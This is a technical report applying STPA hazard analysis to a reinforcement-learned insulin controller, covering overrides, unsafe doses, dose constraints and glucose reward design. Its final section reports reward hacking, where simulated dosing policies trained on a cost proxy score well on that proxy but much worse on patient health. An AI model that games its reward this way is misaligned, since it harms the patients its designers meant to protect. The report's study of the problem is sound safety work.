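| Meal dose | Patient | Policy, once glucose starts to rise |
| Correction | Algorithm, with extra doses from the patient | Policy |
| Suspension | Algorithm or patient | Policy or patient |
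| Exercise | Patient, by switching modes in advance | Policy, once glucose changes |
| Override | Patient | Patient, within what the manufacturer allows |
| Sensor and infusion-set replacement | Patient or caregiver | Patient or caregiver |

The middle column should describe what people do, which may differ from the manual's instructions. *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* (Royston, Ware and colleagues, 2026) covers 48 young people over their first four years on a hybrid loop. Meal doses fell from 5.5 to 3.7 a day, and their share of all insulin fell from 58% to 34%. The researchers attribute this to missed doses and doses too small for the food, with the algorithm making up part of the difference. Time in range fell from 81% to 65%, though some of that fall is probably due to losing the insulin that newly diagnosed people still produce. In these families,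 control of mealtime insulin had partly moved to the algorithm without any change in the design.

### What the controller no longer learns

A trial in adolescents using the MiniMed 780G, a hybrid system from Medtronic, gives some idea of how much meal information helps. According to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*, participants who chose one of three preset meal sizes averaged 73.5% time in range, compared with 80.3% for those who counted carbohydrate, a difference of about an hour and a half a day. Both groups still announced their meals, so the trial doesn't show what happens when users don't announce them.

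Exercise is harder, because the device would have to reduce insulin well before the exercise starts, and a heart-rate sensor can only detect a run already in progress. Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, cite a trial in 12 adolescents and a simulation of 100 virtual patients that both linked unannounced exercise to hypoglycaemia.

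The exercise setting on the 780G also carries information about food. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* explains that the setting blocks automatic corrections when glucose rises because the user ate carbohydrate before or during activity. This guards against the same mistake as giving a meal-sized dose after glucose tablets, and a policy that doesn't use announcements would lose that protection.

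Illness and hormonal changes can alter insulin needs for days. The patient may know the reason on the first morning, but a controller has only glucose readings. Most of the 24 adults, adolescents and parents interviewed for *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use* came to want more ways to tell their closed loop about factors such as illness, hormonal changes and changes of routine.

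The shift also removes a second check on the dose. When a hybrid device proposes 12 units for a bowl of soup, the user can notice the error before confirming. The device can also check the user's request. The 780G has a "safe meal bolus" function that reduces a requested dose when the algorithm predicts a low, according to *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an Italian position statement. A hybrid loop already makes automatic basal changes without anyone's approval, but those are usually small. A fully closed loop also delivers the largest doses of the day without anyone seeing them first.

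### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the habit of relying on automated cues instead of looking for information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, gives a formal definition that covers omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the automation didn't flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong automated instruction. Complacency is a related failure in which someone monitors a system too little and the joint performance of person and machine suffers. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift.

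A fully closed loop leaves less room for commission errors, because the user no longer decides whether to accept a proposed meal dose, but omission errors remain. Suppose the tube slips out during dinner. Glucose climbs, as it often does after dinner, and the user assumes the device is correcting it. That assumption will seem more reasonable the better the device has worked for the past six months.

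Much of the evidence on how insulin users behave comes from interviews and surveys, which are better at showing that a behaviour occurs than how often it causes harm. In *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, Nefs (2022) found reports consistent with complacency, in which users relied on the algorithm, forgot key tasks and lost skill at counting carbohydrate. *What Training, Support, and Resourcing Do Health Professionals Need* reports that professionals in one trial also worried about this, because their patients needed less help and staff had fewer chances to reinforce how to adjust basal rates and meal ratios if the device failed. The concern is plausible, but none of these sources measures how well long-term users dose by hand after the device stops.

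Other users trust the device too little. Lawton and colleagues interviewed one person who did "fight the machine" for a couple of months, and others who kept making small manual corrections out of decades of habit. Nefs describes users who enter "fake carbohydrates", meals they don't intend to eat, to get more insulin. Many don't tell their clinicians. In other cases the clinicians recommend it. The Italian statement advises pregnant users of the 780G to add 10–70% to the carbohydrate they enter for a meal when the device would otherwise cut the dose, but advises against relying on the same method with Control-IQ.

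False entries may also show up in pump records. Atik-Altinok, Mansuroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Does minimed 780G™ insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake*, compared announced carbohydrate with food diaries for 29 young users. After three months, users announced 221 grams a day but recorded 185 in their diaries. After six months, the figures were 230 and 184. Phantom meals could explain the gap, but so could overestimated portions or incomplete diaries. A policy trained on such records could therefore learn from carbohydrate that nobody ate.

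Alarms are supposed to get people to intervene. One Control-IQ user counted 35 in a single day and was ready to throw the system away. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* reviews a survey in which about 25% of parents and caregivers admitted to not responding when a child's glucose alarm went off repeatedly. Blauw and colleagues recommend alarms only for problems that need action from the user, and they would not count remote alarms to relatives as a safety measure. Their approach works for an adult who lives alone, but a two-year-old can't respond to an alarm, so the design has to include the caregiver's response.

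Better devices reduce some of these problems. *Closed-loop systems* reports a 33% discontinuation rate after 12 months among adults using the 670G, an early Medtronic system with many alarms and calibrations. Its successor, the 780G, is much easier to use. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* reports that more than 100,000 users kept it in automatic mode 90% of the time.

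### Taking over at short notice

Besides maintaining the device and treating lows, people have to take over when automation stops. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports the main trial of an advanced MiniMed system, in which participants left automatic mode 1.2 times a week on average. The most common reasons were that the user switched it off, missed a calibration or let a sensor expire. About a quarter of exits happened overnight, or roughly 16 a year per person. The trial recorded no ketoacidosis and no serious event due to the device, so most handovers evidently end well. But its participants were used to dosing insulin for their own meals, and someone who had spent three years in a fully closed loop would be less practised.

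Blauw and colleagues require that, at handover, the user can tell whether automation is running and can see the insulin already delivered. Current displays don't always meet the second requirement. The 780G's "Active Insulin" figure includes meal and correction doses but leaves out automatic basal insulin, even when the algorithm has been giving far more of it than usual.

Suppose automatic basal delivery has left two extra units still to act when the sensor fails at midnight. The user measures 200 mg/dL with a finger-prick test, and the display shows no active insulin. With a sensitivity factor of 40 mg/dL per unit, two units should bring glucose down to 120, so the user gives two. But four units will act:

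200 − (4 × 40) = 40 mg/dL

The user calculated correctly from an incomplete number. A learned policy could make the gap much larger, because it might deliver a whole meal's worth of insulin through changes in the pump rate. If the manufacturer kept the same display convention, the displayed figure would omit nearly all of the relevant insulin.

### Boost: an override inside the algorithm

The Cambridge hybrid system, CamAPS FX, has a mode called Boost that lets users request more insulin without choosing a dose. Boost raises automatic delivery by about 35% for a period the user sets, still responds to glucose, and switches off once glucose reaches the target. Users turn it on for minor illness, for premenstrual changes, or after a meal that has raised glucose unusually high.

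*Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* (Ware, Wilinska and colleagues, 2022) is a retrospective analysis of eight weeks of data from four trials. It compared each participant's days with at least 30 minutes of Boost against their own days without it. The analysis included only the 76 of 143 participants who had at least ten days of each kind, and they ranged from young children to people aged 80.

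| | Boost days (1,785) | Days without Boost (2,148) | Mean difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 3.18% | 3.28% | −0.10 (−0.28 to 0.07) |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 0.60% | 0.57% | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.09) |
| Time above 300 mg/dL | 2.37% | 0.98% | 1.39 (1.01 to 1.77) |
| Time in range | 69.1% | 78.6% | −9.5 (−11.8 to −7.2) |

Ware and colleagues conclude that Boost is safe in all age groups. The upper end of the interval for time below 54 mg/dL is reassuring, at about 80 seconds a day. But people used Boost on days when their glucose was already high, and the study can't show how many lows those days would have had without it. Boost also ran for a median of only 103 minutes on the days people used it. Because the researchers divided the data at midnight, a low at 2 a.m. caused by Boost at 11 p.m. would count towards the next day. They acknowledge that they could have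 underestimated delayed lows. The comparison also leaves out most occasional users, who may be the most likely to misjudge when to press the button.

A larger analysis has a similar difficulty. Royston, Bergford and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″*, examined a year of data from 7,464 users. The median user spent 0.0% of Boost time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 2.1% of the time when neither mode was on. But Boost started at an average of 229 mg/dL and typically lasted about an hour, so much of its insulin would act after the measurement ended. In Ease-off, which reduces insulin, the median user spent 7.0% of the time below 70 mg/dL. People switch on Ease-off when they expect a low and Boost when their glucose is high, so the figures largely reflect those choices rather than the modes' effects.

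The individual incidents are more informative for a hazard analysis. One user had severe hypoglycaemia after starting Boost shortly after a manual correction that was too large. Another developed ketoacidosis with Ease-off on, which the researchers attribute to a failed infusion set. They don't attribute either event to the modes. An STPA would still include both, because analysts use it to find harmful combinations of actions. A designer could block one such combination by preventing users from starting Boost soon after a manual correction.

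### Telling a safeguard from a double dose

There is a strong case for taking insulin decisions away from people. *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm* cites a study in which adults with diabetes averaged 59% on a test of the carbohydrate in foods they often ate, and 82% overestimated, by an average of 40%. Someone who takes one unit for every 10 grams and makes that error on a 60-gram meal gets 2.4 units too many. If each unit lowers their glucose by 40 mg/dL, the excess lowers it by an extra 96 mg/dL. Closed-loop users also value how the algorithm compensates for forgotten doses. In *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, all the interviewees described a lighter burden without meal announcements, although a small questionnaire comparison found no significant change in their confidence about hypoglycaemia.

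The case for keeping overrides is that people sometimes have information the controller can't get. To judge a particular override, an analyst can first establish what the person knew, then check whether the controller received accurate information about what they did.

| Override | What the person may know | What the controller receives | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra dose through the pump | A high is lasting longer than usual | The dose | The algorithm has already dosed for the same high |
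| Injection with a pen | The tube may have failed | Nothing | The tube was working, and both doses act |
| Phantom carbohydrate | Insulin needs have risen | A meal that doesn't exist | The forecast is too high |
| Boost | Insulin needs have risen | A request for more insulin | The user has just given a correction |
| Exercise mode | A run starts in an hour | A higher target | The mode hides a failed tube |

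Phantom carbohydrate shows why the second question matters. Suppose a user at 200 mg/dL wants three extra units. If they enter the dose as a correction, a forecasting algorithm subtracts 120 mg/dL and predicts 80, so it holds back further insulin. If they enter 30 grams of imaginary food instead, the algorithm gives the same three units but predicts that the food will cancel them out, so its forecast stays at 200 and it may add more insulin. *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* quotes a woman using open-source software who described using this effect on purpose to make the system more aggressive. She may have had a good reason for wanting more insulin, but she had to give the controller false information to get it.

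The analyst can then run the same simulated moment with and without the override, using the measurable hazards from the first step. If stopping the pump just after the override can no longer keep glucose above 54 mg/dL, the override has created the overdose hazard. If the simulated patient was already in that state and the override reduced the insulin still to come, it was a safeguard, though the patient will still need carbohydrate. The analyst should also check any override that reduces insulin against the three-hour limit on missing insulin. These runs should be repeated with the person acting 20 minutes late or misjudging the situation, because an override is a weak safeguard if it helps only when the user is right.

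If a designer responded by removing manual doses from the device, a worried user could still inject insulin with a pen. The controller would have no record of that dose and would keep treating the same high glucose.

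## Identifying unsafe doses: a worked example

A pen injection that the controller knows nothing about can turn its next correction, otherwise a reasonable dose, into an overdose. In the third step of STPA, the team collects situations like this for each command in the control structure. The command that matters most here is "the policy sets the insulin dose". Leveson and Thomas write every unsafe control action in five parts, which are the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard. For example:

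*The policy* (controller) *gives too much* (type) *correction insulin* (action) *while an earlier correction is still acting* (context), *leading to an overdose* (hazard).

The hazards are the measurable states from the first step, which need short names:

- **Overdose:** insulin on board is enough to take glucose below 54 mg/dL.
- **Missing insulin:** almost none has reached the body for three hours.
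- **Prolonged high:** glucose has been above 180 mg/dL for more than 30% of the past two weeks.

### One correction in numbers

Suppose a user's glucose is 180 mg/dL and the target is 110 mg/dL. One unit of insulin lowers this user's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and one unit from an earlier correction is still active.

full correction = (180 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.4 units

remaining need = 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 units

If the policy gives 0.4 units, a total of 1.4 will act and glucose will settle at 110. A policy that ignores the unit on board gives the full 1.4, so 2.4 units will act:

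180 − (2.4 × 50) = 60 mg/dL

Clinicians call this insulin stacking. A value of 60 is low but still above 54, so by this arithmetic the dose does not quite cause the overdose hazard. It still belongs on the list of unsafe control actions, because Leveson and Thomas define these as actions that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Here, a sensor that reads about 4% too high is enough to put the true result below 54. With the correct dose of 0.4 units, the sensor would have to read about 45% too high to do the same.

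If the policy still ignores insulin on board at its next reading, five minutes later, it will give another 1.4 units. The formula then predicts −10 mg/dL, which is impossible, but a result this low means the user will need sugar urgently.

For simplicity, the calculation assumes that basal insulin exactly meets the body's background need, that no food is left to absorb, and that every unit of insulin has the same effect at any time of day. It also assumes that the sensor reading and the figure for insulin on board are correct. It predicts the final glucose level but not the levels along the way.

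The estimate of insulin on board depends partly on a setting. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* describes a pump whose estimate falls in a straight line over a duration that the user or clinician chooses. With a duration of four hours, two units given two hours ago leave one unit on board. If the duration were set to two hours, the pump would count no insulin on board and recommend the full 1.4 units, so it could stack insulin even though its software subtracts insulin on board.

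Working dose calculators add more terms. The formula in *AIDCare*, a prototype for diabetes care, includes insulin for food, sets a maximum dose and never gives a dose below zero. If the example had two units of insulin on board, the sum would be −0.6 units, so the calculator would recommend no insulin.

The Omnipod 5 calculator also uses the glucose trend. *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator* (Pinsker, Church and colleagues, 2022) explains that the calculator can raise a recommended dose by up to 30% when glucose is rising and cut it to zero when glucose is falling. In the trial, 25 people used a standard calculator for one week and the Omnipod 5 calculator for the next. Time below 70 mg/dL in the four hours after a dose fell from 2.8% to 2.1%. The participants also switched from finger-prick values to sensor values between the two weeks, so the trend adjustment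 may not explain the whole difference.

### The same dose in other contexts

The dose of 0.4 units is correct in the example. Throughout the table, the sensor reading is 180 mg/dL and the recorded insulin on board is one unit, while one other factor changes at a time. The user needs one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate.

| Context | Final glucose without the dose | Final glucose with 0.4 units |
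|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 130 | 110 |
| Glucose is falling and will lose 60 mg/dL for reasons other than the recorded insulin | 70 | 50 |
| Exercise doubles the effect of each unit | 80 | 40 |
| The sensor reads 180 but true glucose is 120 | 70 | 50 |
| The user announced a 15-gram snack, received 1.5 units for it and didn't eat it | 55 | 35 |
| The user takes a full correction of 1.4 units at the same moment | 60 | 40 |
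| The infusion set is blocked, so neither the earlier unit nor this dose reaches the body | 180 and rising | 180 and rising |

In five of these contexts, 0.4 units takes glucose from above 54 mg/dL to below it. Such a small dose is enough because all five are close to the threshold. With a faster fall or a larger uneaten meal, the user would have been in the hazardous state before the policy acted.

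The policy may receive identical inputs in several of these rows. Victoria-Montesinos, Llopis-Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*, point out that the same sensor value can come from a body that is fasting, digesting a meal or recovering from exercise. During moderate exercise, muscles take up more glucose while leftover insulin limits the liver's supply. The paper cites a study of everyday activity among users of three commercial systems, in which hypoglycaemia occurred in 20% of sessions. Correction doses during exercise are also a known problem, and some systems keep giving them even after the user has set a higher glucose target, according to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*.

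The uneaten-snack scenario applies only to devices that accept meal announcements. The simultaneous-correction scenario can happen on any device that lets the user request insulin, because the user and the device then both act on the same glucose reading. Each dose might be reasonable if the other were not given.

The blocked infusion set creates the opposite danger, too little insulin. The policy's command is harmless because no insulin arrives, and Leveson and Thomas wait until the fourth step to consider commands that are not carried out. But the policy can take an unsafe control action when the user fits a new set. Suppose the user has had no insulin for hours, glucose has reached 280 mg/dL, and the pump has recorded three units that never entered the body. The full correction is 3.4 units, but the policy subtracts the three recorded units and gives 0.4, so glucose falls only to about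 260.

### Going through the four types

The table below applies the four types of error to the policy's dose. Leveson and Thomas divide the second type, giving the action, into cases where no amount is safe, the amount is too large or too small, or the direction is wrong. An insulin-only pump can't get the direction wrong because it can't give a negative dose, but a device that also carries glucagon could give the wrong hormone.

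| Controller | Type | Action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Not given | Any insulin | The pump has delivered nothing for two hours and glucose is above target | Missing insulin |
| Policy | Not given | Extra insulin for food | The user has eaten without announcing it | Prolonged high |
| Policy | Given | Any insulin | Insulin on board is already enough to take glucose below 54 mg/dL | Overdose |
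| Policy | Given, too much | Correction | An earlier correction is still acting | Overdose |
| Policy | Given, too little | Correction | The user has just replaced a set that had been blocked for two hours | Missing insulin |
| Policy | Given too early | Meal dose | The user has announced a meal but hasn't started eating | Overdose |
| Policy | Given too late | Meal dose | The user has already absorbed most of the food | Overdose |
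| Policy | Continued too long | Raised rate | Glucose is falling after a meal | Overdose |
| Policy | Continued too long | Suspension of insulin | The low that prompted it has passed | Missing insulin |
| Policy | Stopped too soon | Raised rate | A fatty meal is still raising glucose | Prolonged high |
| Policy | Stopped too soon | Suspension of insulin | The user is still exercising | Overdose |

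The errors listed under prolonged high blood sugar do serious harm only if they recur, but a single late meal dose can cause an overdose because the insulin peaks after most of the meal has been absorbed.

The last two types apply only to actions with a duration. A pump rate has a duration because the policy can hold it over many cycles. An analyst could instead treat each five-minute dose as a separate action and record "stopped too soon" as "not given in the next cycle", which would cover the same problems. Analysts also classify some errors differently. In its drone example, *RL-STPA* classifies an action that is too weak under duration, whereas Leveson and Thomas classify it under actions given. The difference doesn't matter as long as the team is consistent and lists the error somewhere.

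Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete. The team has to think of the contexts itself, with no guarantee that it has found them all.

### Dividing the day into phases

A team can't list every action the policy might take, as it could for an on/off switch, because the policy may choose any rate up to the pump's maximum in response to glucose readings and past doses that also vary continuously. Even a coarse grid over one hour of inputs has far too many cells to examine. *RL-STPA* addresses this by dividing a task into phases and looking for unsafe actions in each. For a delivery drone, the phases were take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing.

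Someone's day with diabetes can be divided in a similar way:

| Phase | How the policy could give too much | How the policy could give too little |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight | It doses normally after afternoon exercise has lowered insulin needs | It keeps insulin suspended after a low has passed |
| Meal | It gives a meal-sized dose for glucose tablets | It returns to the basal rate while the user is still absorbing food |
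| After a correction | It corrects the same high twice | It withholds more insulin although the first dose was too small |
| Exercise | It corrects a high during a long run | It suspends insulin during sprints that raise glucose |
| Sensor or infusion-set change | It trusts a new sensor that reads too high | It counts insulin that the old set never delivered |

The sensor-change row deserves attention because users replace the sensor repeatedly for as long as they use the device. Blauw and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a replacement sensor took hours to become reasonably accurate, and more than 12 hours in their own experience. Sensors have improved since then, so a team should use accuracy data for its own sensor model.

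There are eight possible errors if too much, too little, too early and too late are counted separately. Checking each error in each of the five phases gives 40 cells. A cell may hold several entries or none, but a team can work through all 40 in a few meetings.

A drone finishes one phase before it starts the next, but a user's phases may overlap, as when someone goes for a run an hour after lunch with a sensor fitted that morning. The team therefore also needs to examine combinations of phases. The five phases form ten pairs, which add 80 cells. Some triples matter too, and the team can select those with help from device users.

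The phases describe what is actually happening to the user, so a run counts as exercise even if the policy hasn't detected it yet. The team can later use the same phases to organise simulator tests.

### From entries to constraints

Leveson and Thomas turn each unsafe control action into a constraint by inverting it. In "the policy gives too much correction insulin while an earlier correction is still acting", "gives" becomes "must not give". Software can check this constraint only if "too much" is replaced by a number. Their handbook's examples use "TBD" where a number is missing, so engineers can write the constraint first and ask clinicians for the value later.

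One possible constraint is that no dose may take projected glucose below 70 mg/dL, which leaves a margin of 16 above the overdose threshold. For the user in the example, with no food left to absorb:

largest dose = (glucose − 70) ÷ 50 − insulin on board

The team can adapt the formula to other contexts. In every row below, the sensor reads 180 mg/dL and the patient has one unit of insulin still active from earlier doses.

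| Context | Change to the formula | Largest dose |
|---|---|---|
| Steady glucose | None | 1.2 units |
| Glucose falling by 2 mg/dL a minute | Use the value expected in 30 minutes, which is 120 | 0 |
| Exercise | Assume that one unit lowers glucose by 100 | 0.1 units |
| New sensor | Assume that the reading is 25% too high, so true glucose is 144 | 0.48 units |
| User has just taken 1.4 units | Add them to insulin on board | 0 |

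The stacked dose of 1.4 units violates the constraint in every row. The correct dose of 0.4 units satisfies it with steady glucose and with a new sensor. In the first row, the constraint allows up to three times the dose the user needs, because it is meant to rule out only dangerous doses, and the policy chooses among the rest.

The constraint on falling glucose should use a rate in mg/dL per minute rather than trend arrows, because the meaning of an arrow depends on the manufacturer. According to *Using trend arrows in continuous glucose monitoring systems for insulin adjustment*, a Brazilian position statement, a single upward arrow means a predicted rise of 30–60 mg/dL over half an hour on two Medtronic systems and 60–90 mg/dL on a Dexcom sensor.

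The entries describe actual conditions, but constraints can use only information the device can obtain, so translating each entry into a constraint requires a substitute. A discounted sensor reading can stand in for true glucose, and a heart-rate signal for exercise. For an uneaten meal, the substitute might be that glucose has not risen 40 minutes after the meal announcement, but by then much of the insulin is already in the body.

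Food causes a larger problem. Someone at 120 mg/dL who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate needs six units, but the formula allows only one. The designer has to add the expected effect of food, so the constraint depends on a meal the user may not eat. In a device where users don't announce meals, it would depend on the software's estimate of whether a meal has begun. The designer must then decide how much of an unconfirmed meal to count, balancing the risk of an overdose against prolonged high glucose after every meal.

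Simpler constraints already exist. BC Children's Hospital's *Insulin Calculators and Apps* offers a calculator that ignores insulin on board, so the hospital restricts its use to three or more hours after the last dose. The algorithm in *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* caps each correction at two units and requires more than 120 minutes between corrections.

Neither of those last two rules would stop the stacked dose by itself. If the user received two units just over two hours ago and insulin on board falls linearly over four hours, about one unit remains, and the new dose of 1.4 units is under the cap. The three-hour rule does better because only half a unit would remain by then, and a full correction at 180 mg/dL would bring glucose down to 85. But it delays treatment for someone whose first correction was too small.

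The team also needs constraints against underdosing. One might require the policy to restart insulin at the basal rate or higher if the pump has delivered nothing for two hours and glucose is above target and not falling. This takes effect an hour before the missing-insulin hazard. It doesn't help with a blocked infusion set, because the pump's record still shows insulin being delivered. That needs a separate constraint that alerts the user when glucose keeps rising despite large recorded doses.

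### What a poor list looks like

A weak list can look thorough because it is long. These four entries all sound like safety problems, but none can be converted into a useful constraint as written:

| Poor entry | What is wrong | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| The policy gives too much insulin | It has no context | The policy gives a full correction while an earlier one is still acting |
| The policy gives a dose that causes a seizure | It has an outcome instead of a context | The policy gives any insulin when insulin on board is already enough to take glucose below 54 mg/dL |
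| The sensor reads too high | It is a cause | The policy gives a correction when true glucose is at or below target |
| The policy gives a meal dose because it wrongly detects a meal | It describes a belief | The policy gives a meal dose after the user has eaten only glucose tablets |

If the entry mentions only a faulty sensor, the team will fix the sensor. Recording the unsafe action itself, a correction given at a true glucose of 110, will lead the team to also look for other causes, such as a wrong glucose target or a policy that responds too strongly to a rise.

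The insulin case study has some of these faults. The examples that Rismani and colleagues give from its 17 unsafe control actions include too large a dose, with no context stated, and inaccurate glucose data, which is a cause rather than a control action. Their guideline does require a context, but the context column in its sample table contains "Recidivism algorithm in criminal justice", which is a field of use. The equivalent for insulin would be "artificial pancreas in type 1 diabetes", which applies to every dose the device gives, safe or unsafe.

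A well-written list of constraints can still cover only overdosing. A reviewer can check for this quickly by imagining a pump that never delivers insulin. If that pump satisfies every constraint, the list doesn't cover underdosing. Imagining a pump that always runs at its maximum rate checks whether the list covers overdosing.

### How a reviewer finds gaps

A reviewer can start by checking that every hazard has entries under several types of error and that every entry leads to a hazard. An entry that leads to no hazard may be the more useful discovery. Suppose an infection doubles a user's insulin needs while the policy keeps dosing at its usual rate. The user could be heading for ketoacidosis, but the entry matches none of the three hazards because some insulin is still arriving and the high glucose has lasted hours rather than weeks. Leveson and Thomas advise revising the hazards in such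 a case. Here the team could add a state in which the body has had much less insulin than it needs for several hours, and ask clinicians what ketone level would show it.

The reviewer should also keep an entry when a safeguard exists. An alarm might not wake the user before a stacked correction does harm, and the team would want to prevent the dose even if the alarm worked.

Software can help find missing combinations. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure that starts with hazards and observable variables, lists every combination of context and action, and marks those that could be hazardous. The variables were glucose, insulin on board and the trend of each. The policy could increase, decrease, stop or maintain insulin. Dividing each variable into two or three bands gives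 roughly 100 combinations, which the paper condenses into 12 rules for a monitor that checks doses while the device runs. Seven rules guard against too little insulin and five against too much.

The rules are precise enough to test on the stacking example. They forbid an increase in insulin only when glucose is below target and falling, so at 180 mg/dL, with a target of 110, they would allow the stacked dose however much insulin is on board. A reviewer with the full grid would find this gap in the cell for "increase insulin, glucose above target, insulin on board high". Zhou and colleagues tested their monitor in simulations without meals or exercise and assumed that the sensor data were correct, so their rules also leave out several of the contexts that made 0.4 units unsafe.

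In a Japanese guidance note on STPA, 向山 (2025) accepts leaving a cell empty when its entry is logically possible but clearly can't happen in practice, provided the analyst records why. For example, a team might leave out meals that are announced but not eaten because its device doesn't take meal announcements. If a software update later adds optional announcements, the team can use its recorded reasons to find which entries to reconsider.

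## Tracing unsafe doses to their causes in the learned controller

In STPA's fourth step, the team works out why the device would give each of the unsafe doses it has listed. The repair depends on the cause. A policy might give a second full correction dose too soon after the first because the pump never confirmed the first, because the policy's inputs leave out past doses, or because its reward penalizes the resulting low less than the extra time at 180 mg/dL that the second dose avoids. A more reliable link to the pump would fix only the missing confirmation.

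Some causes of unsafe doses can arise in any automated insulin device, while others arise only because the dosing rule was learned through training. The team should first check for causes that any device could have, since they can often be found in the logs.

### Causes that any insulin device has

Blauw and colleagues reviewed each part of the loop in 2016, before any such system was on sale. In the comparisons they cite, sensors had average errors of about 11–20%. They considered an average error of around 12% acceptable and worried more about occasional errors of 40% or more.

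A simple correction shows why. The user from the earlier example has a target of 110 mg/dL, and each unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL. If their true glucose is 150, a sensor that reads 12% high shows 168, which leads to a correction of 1.2 units, and glucose settles near 92. A sensor that reads 40% high shows 210, which leads to a correction of two units, and glucose falls to 50.

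| Cause | How the dose goes wrong | Evidence that would confirm it | Design choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly calibrated sensor | Corrections are too large or too small | A finger-prick test disagrees with the sensor | Calibrate only when glucose is steady and in the normal range |
| Pressure on the sensor during sleep | A false low cuts insulin, then the recovery looks like a meal | The reading drops faster than glucose can fall in the body, then climbs steeply | Detect the pattern and ignore the readings |
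| Kinked, leaking or dislodged infusion set | Recorded insulin never reaches the body | Glucose keeps rising despite large doses, then responds after a set change | Compare recorded insulin with its effect on glucose |
| Lost sensor signal | The controller has no current glucose value | The log has gaps | Switch to the fallback mode after 10–20 minutes |
| Lost message from the pump | Insulin on board is wrong | The controller's record and the pump's record differ | Query the pump, and stop automatic dosing if it doesn't answer |
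| Pump or processor fault | The pump delivers a dose that nobody commanded | Delivered insulin exceeds commanded insulin | Cap delivery per period and add a second processor that can stop the pump |

The evidence is sometimes hard to get. Bequette and colleagues note that many infusion-set faults never trigger the pump's own pressure alarm. Their software for detecting pressure on the sensor caught 88% of events over 1,125 nights outside hospital, so about one event in eight still reached the dosing algorithm. The user's sleeping position can also interrupt the sensor's signal, because radio waves travel poorly through water and a body between the sensor and the receiver can block them.

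If the sensor readings were accurate and the pump delivered what the policy commanded, the team can rule out most of the causes in this table. The cause is then probably how the policy turns its inputs into a dose.

### What the reward favours and leaves out

Many glucose rewards use the negative of the clinical risk index introduced earlier. The index is 10 × f(G)², where f(G) = 1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381).

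At 54 mg/dL, ln G is 3.989, and raising it to the power 1.084 gives 4.481. Subtracting 5.381 leaves −0.900, and multiplying by 1.509 gives −1.359. Squaring that and multiplying by 10 gives about 18.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) gives the health reward from a benchmark that several groups share. The reward's risk term has the same form but different constants, with 3.5506 in place of 1.509, 0.8353 in place of 1.084, and 3.7932 in place of 5.381.

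| Glucose (mg/dL) | Clinical risk index | Benchmark's risk term |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 18 | 48 |
| 70 | 8 | 25 |
| 180 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 250 | 22 | 18 |
| Glucose with zero risk | 112 | 139 |

These differences would change how a policy doses. The clinical index penalizes an hour at 180 mg/dL as much as 25 minutes at 54, although 180 is still within the target range. The benchmark's version penalizes an hour at 180 less than one five-minute reading at 54. The clinical index also penalizes 250 more than 54, so a policy trained on it could gain reward by allowing some level 2 lows to shorten highs after meals.

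Both versions score only glucose. A night when the user drank juice at 2 a.m. to stop a fall can score as well as one when they slept through. A reading of 250 mg/dL after a large dinner scores the same as 250 mg/dL when the tube has come out and ketones are building up. Insulin on board affects the score only once it lowers a later reading. A developer can correct some of this by adding terms for rescue carbohydrate and long gaps in insulin, and by separately limiting time below 54 mg/dL.

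### Controllers that scored well on the wrong reward

Reward hacking happens when a policy scores high on the reward used in training, called a proxy, but does badly by the standard its designer cared about.

The shared benchmark goes back to Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained glucose-control policies to reduce health risk, then judged them on monetary cost, counting $0.32 for each unit of insulin and $1,350 for each emergency visit. Larger neural networks lowered the risk of hypoglycaemia more than smaller ones but gave more insulin, and the total cost was higher. The higher cost matters to a patient who pays for insulin, but it isn't evidence that a policy harmed anyone's health.

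Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, swapped the two rewards, training on cost and judging on health. They began with a policy that imitated a PID controller. In the situations this starting policy produced, cost and health rewards were correlated, so cost could pass for a reasonable proxy. They then trained new policies in the simulator and scored them on the health reward, where values closer to zero are better:

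| Policy | Health reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on cost alone | −599.0 |
| Trained on cost, with a penalty for choosing different doses from the starting policy | −74.8 |
| Trained on cost, with a penalty for reaching different combinations of patient state and dose | −47.6 |
| Trained on the health reward itself | −43.4 |

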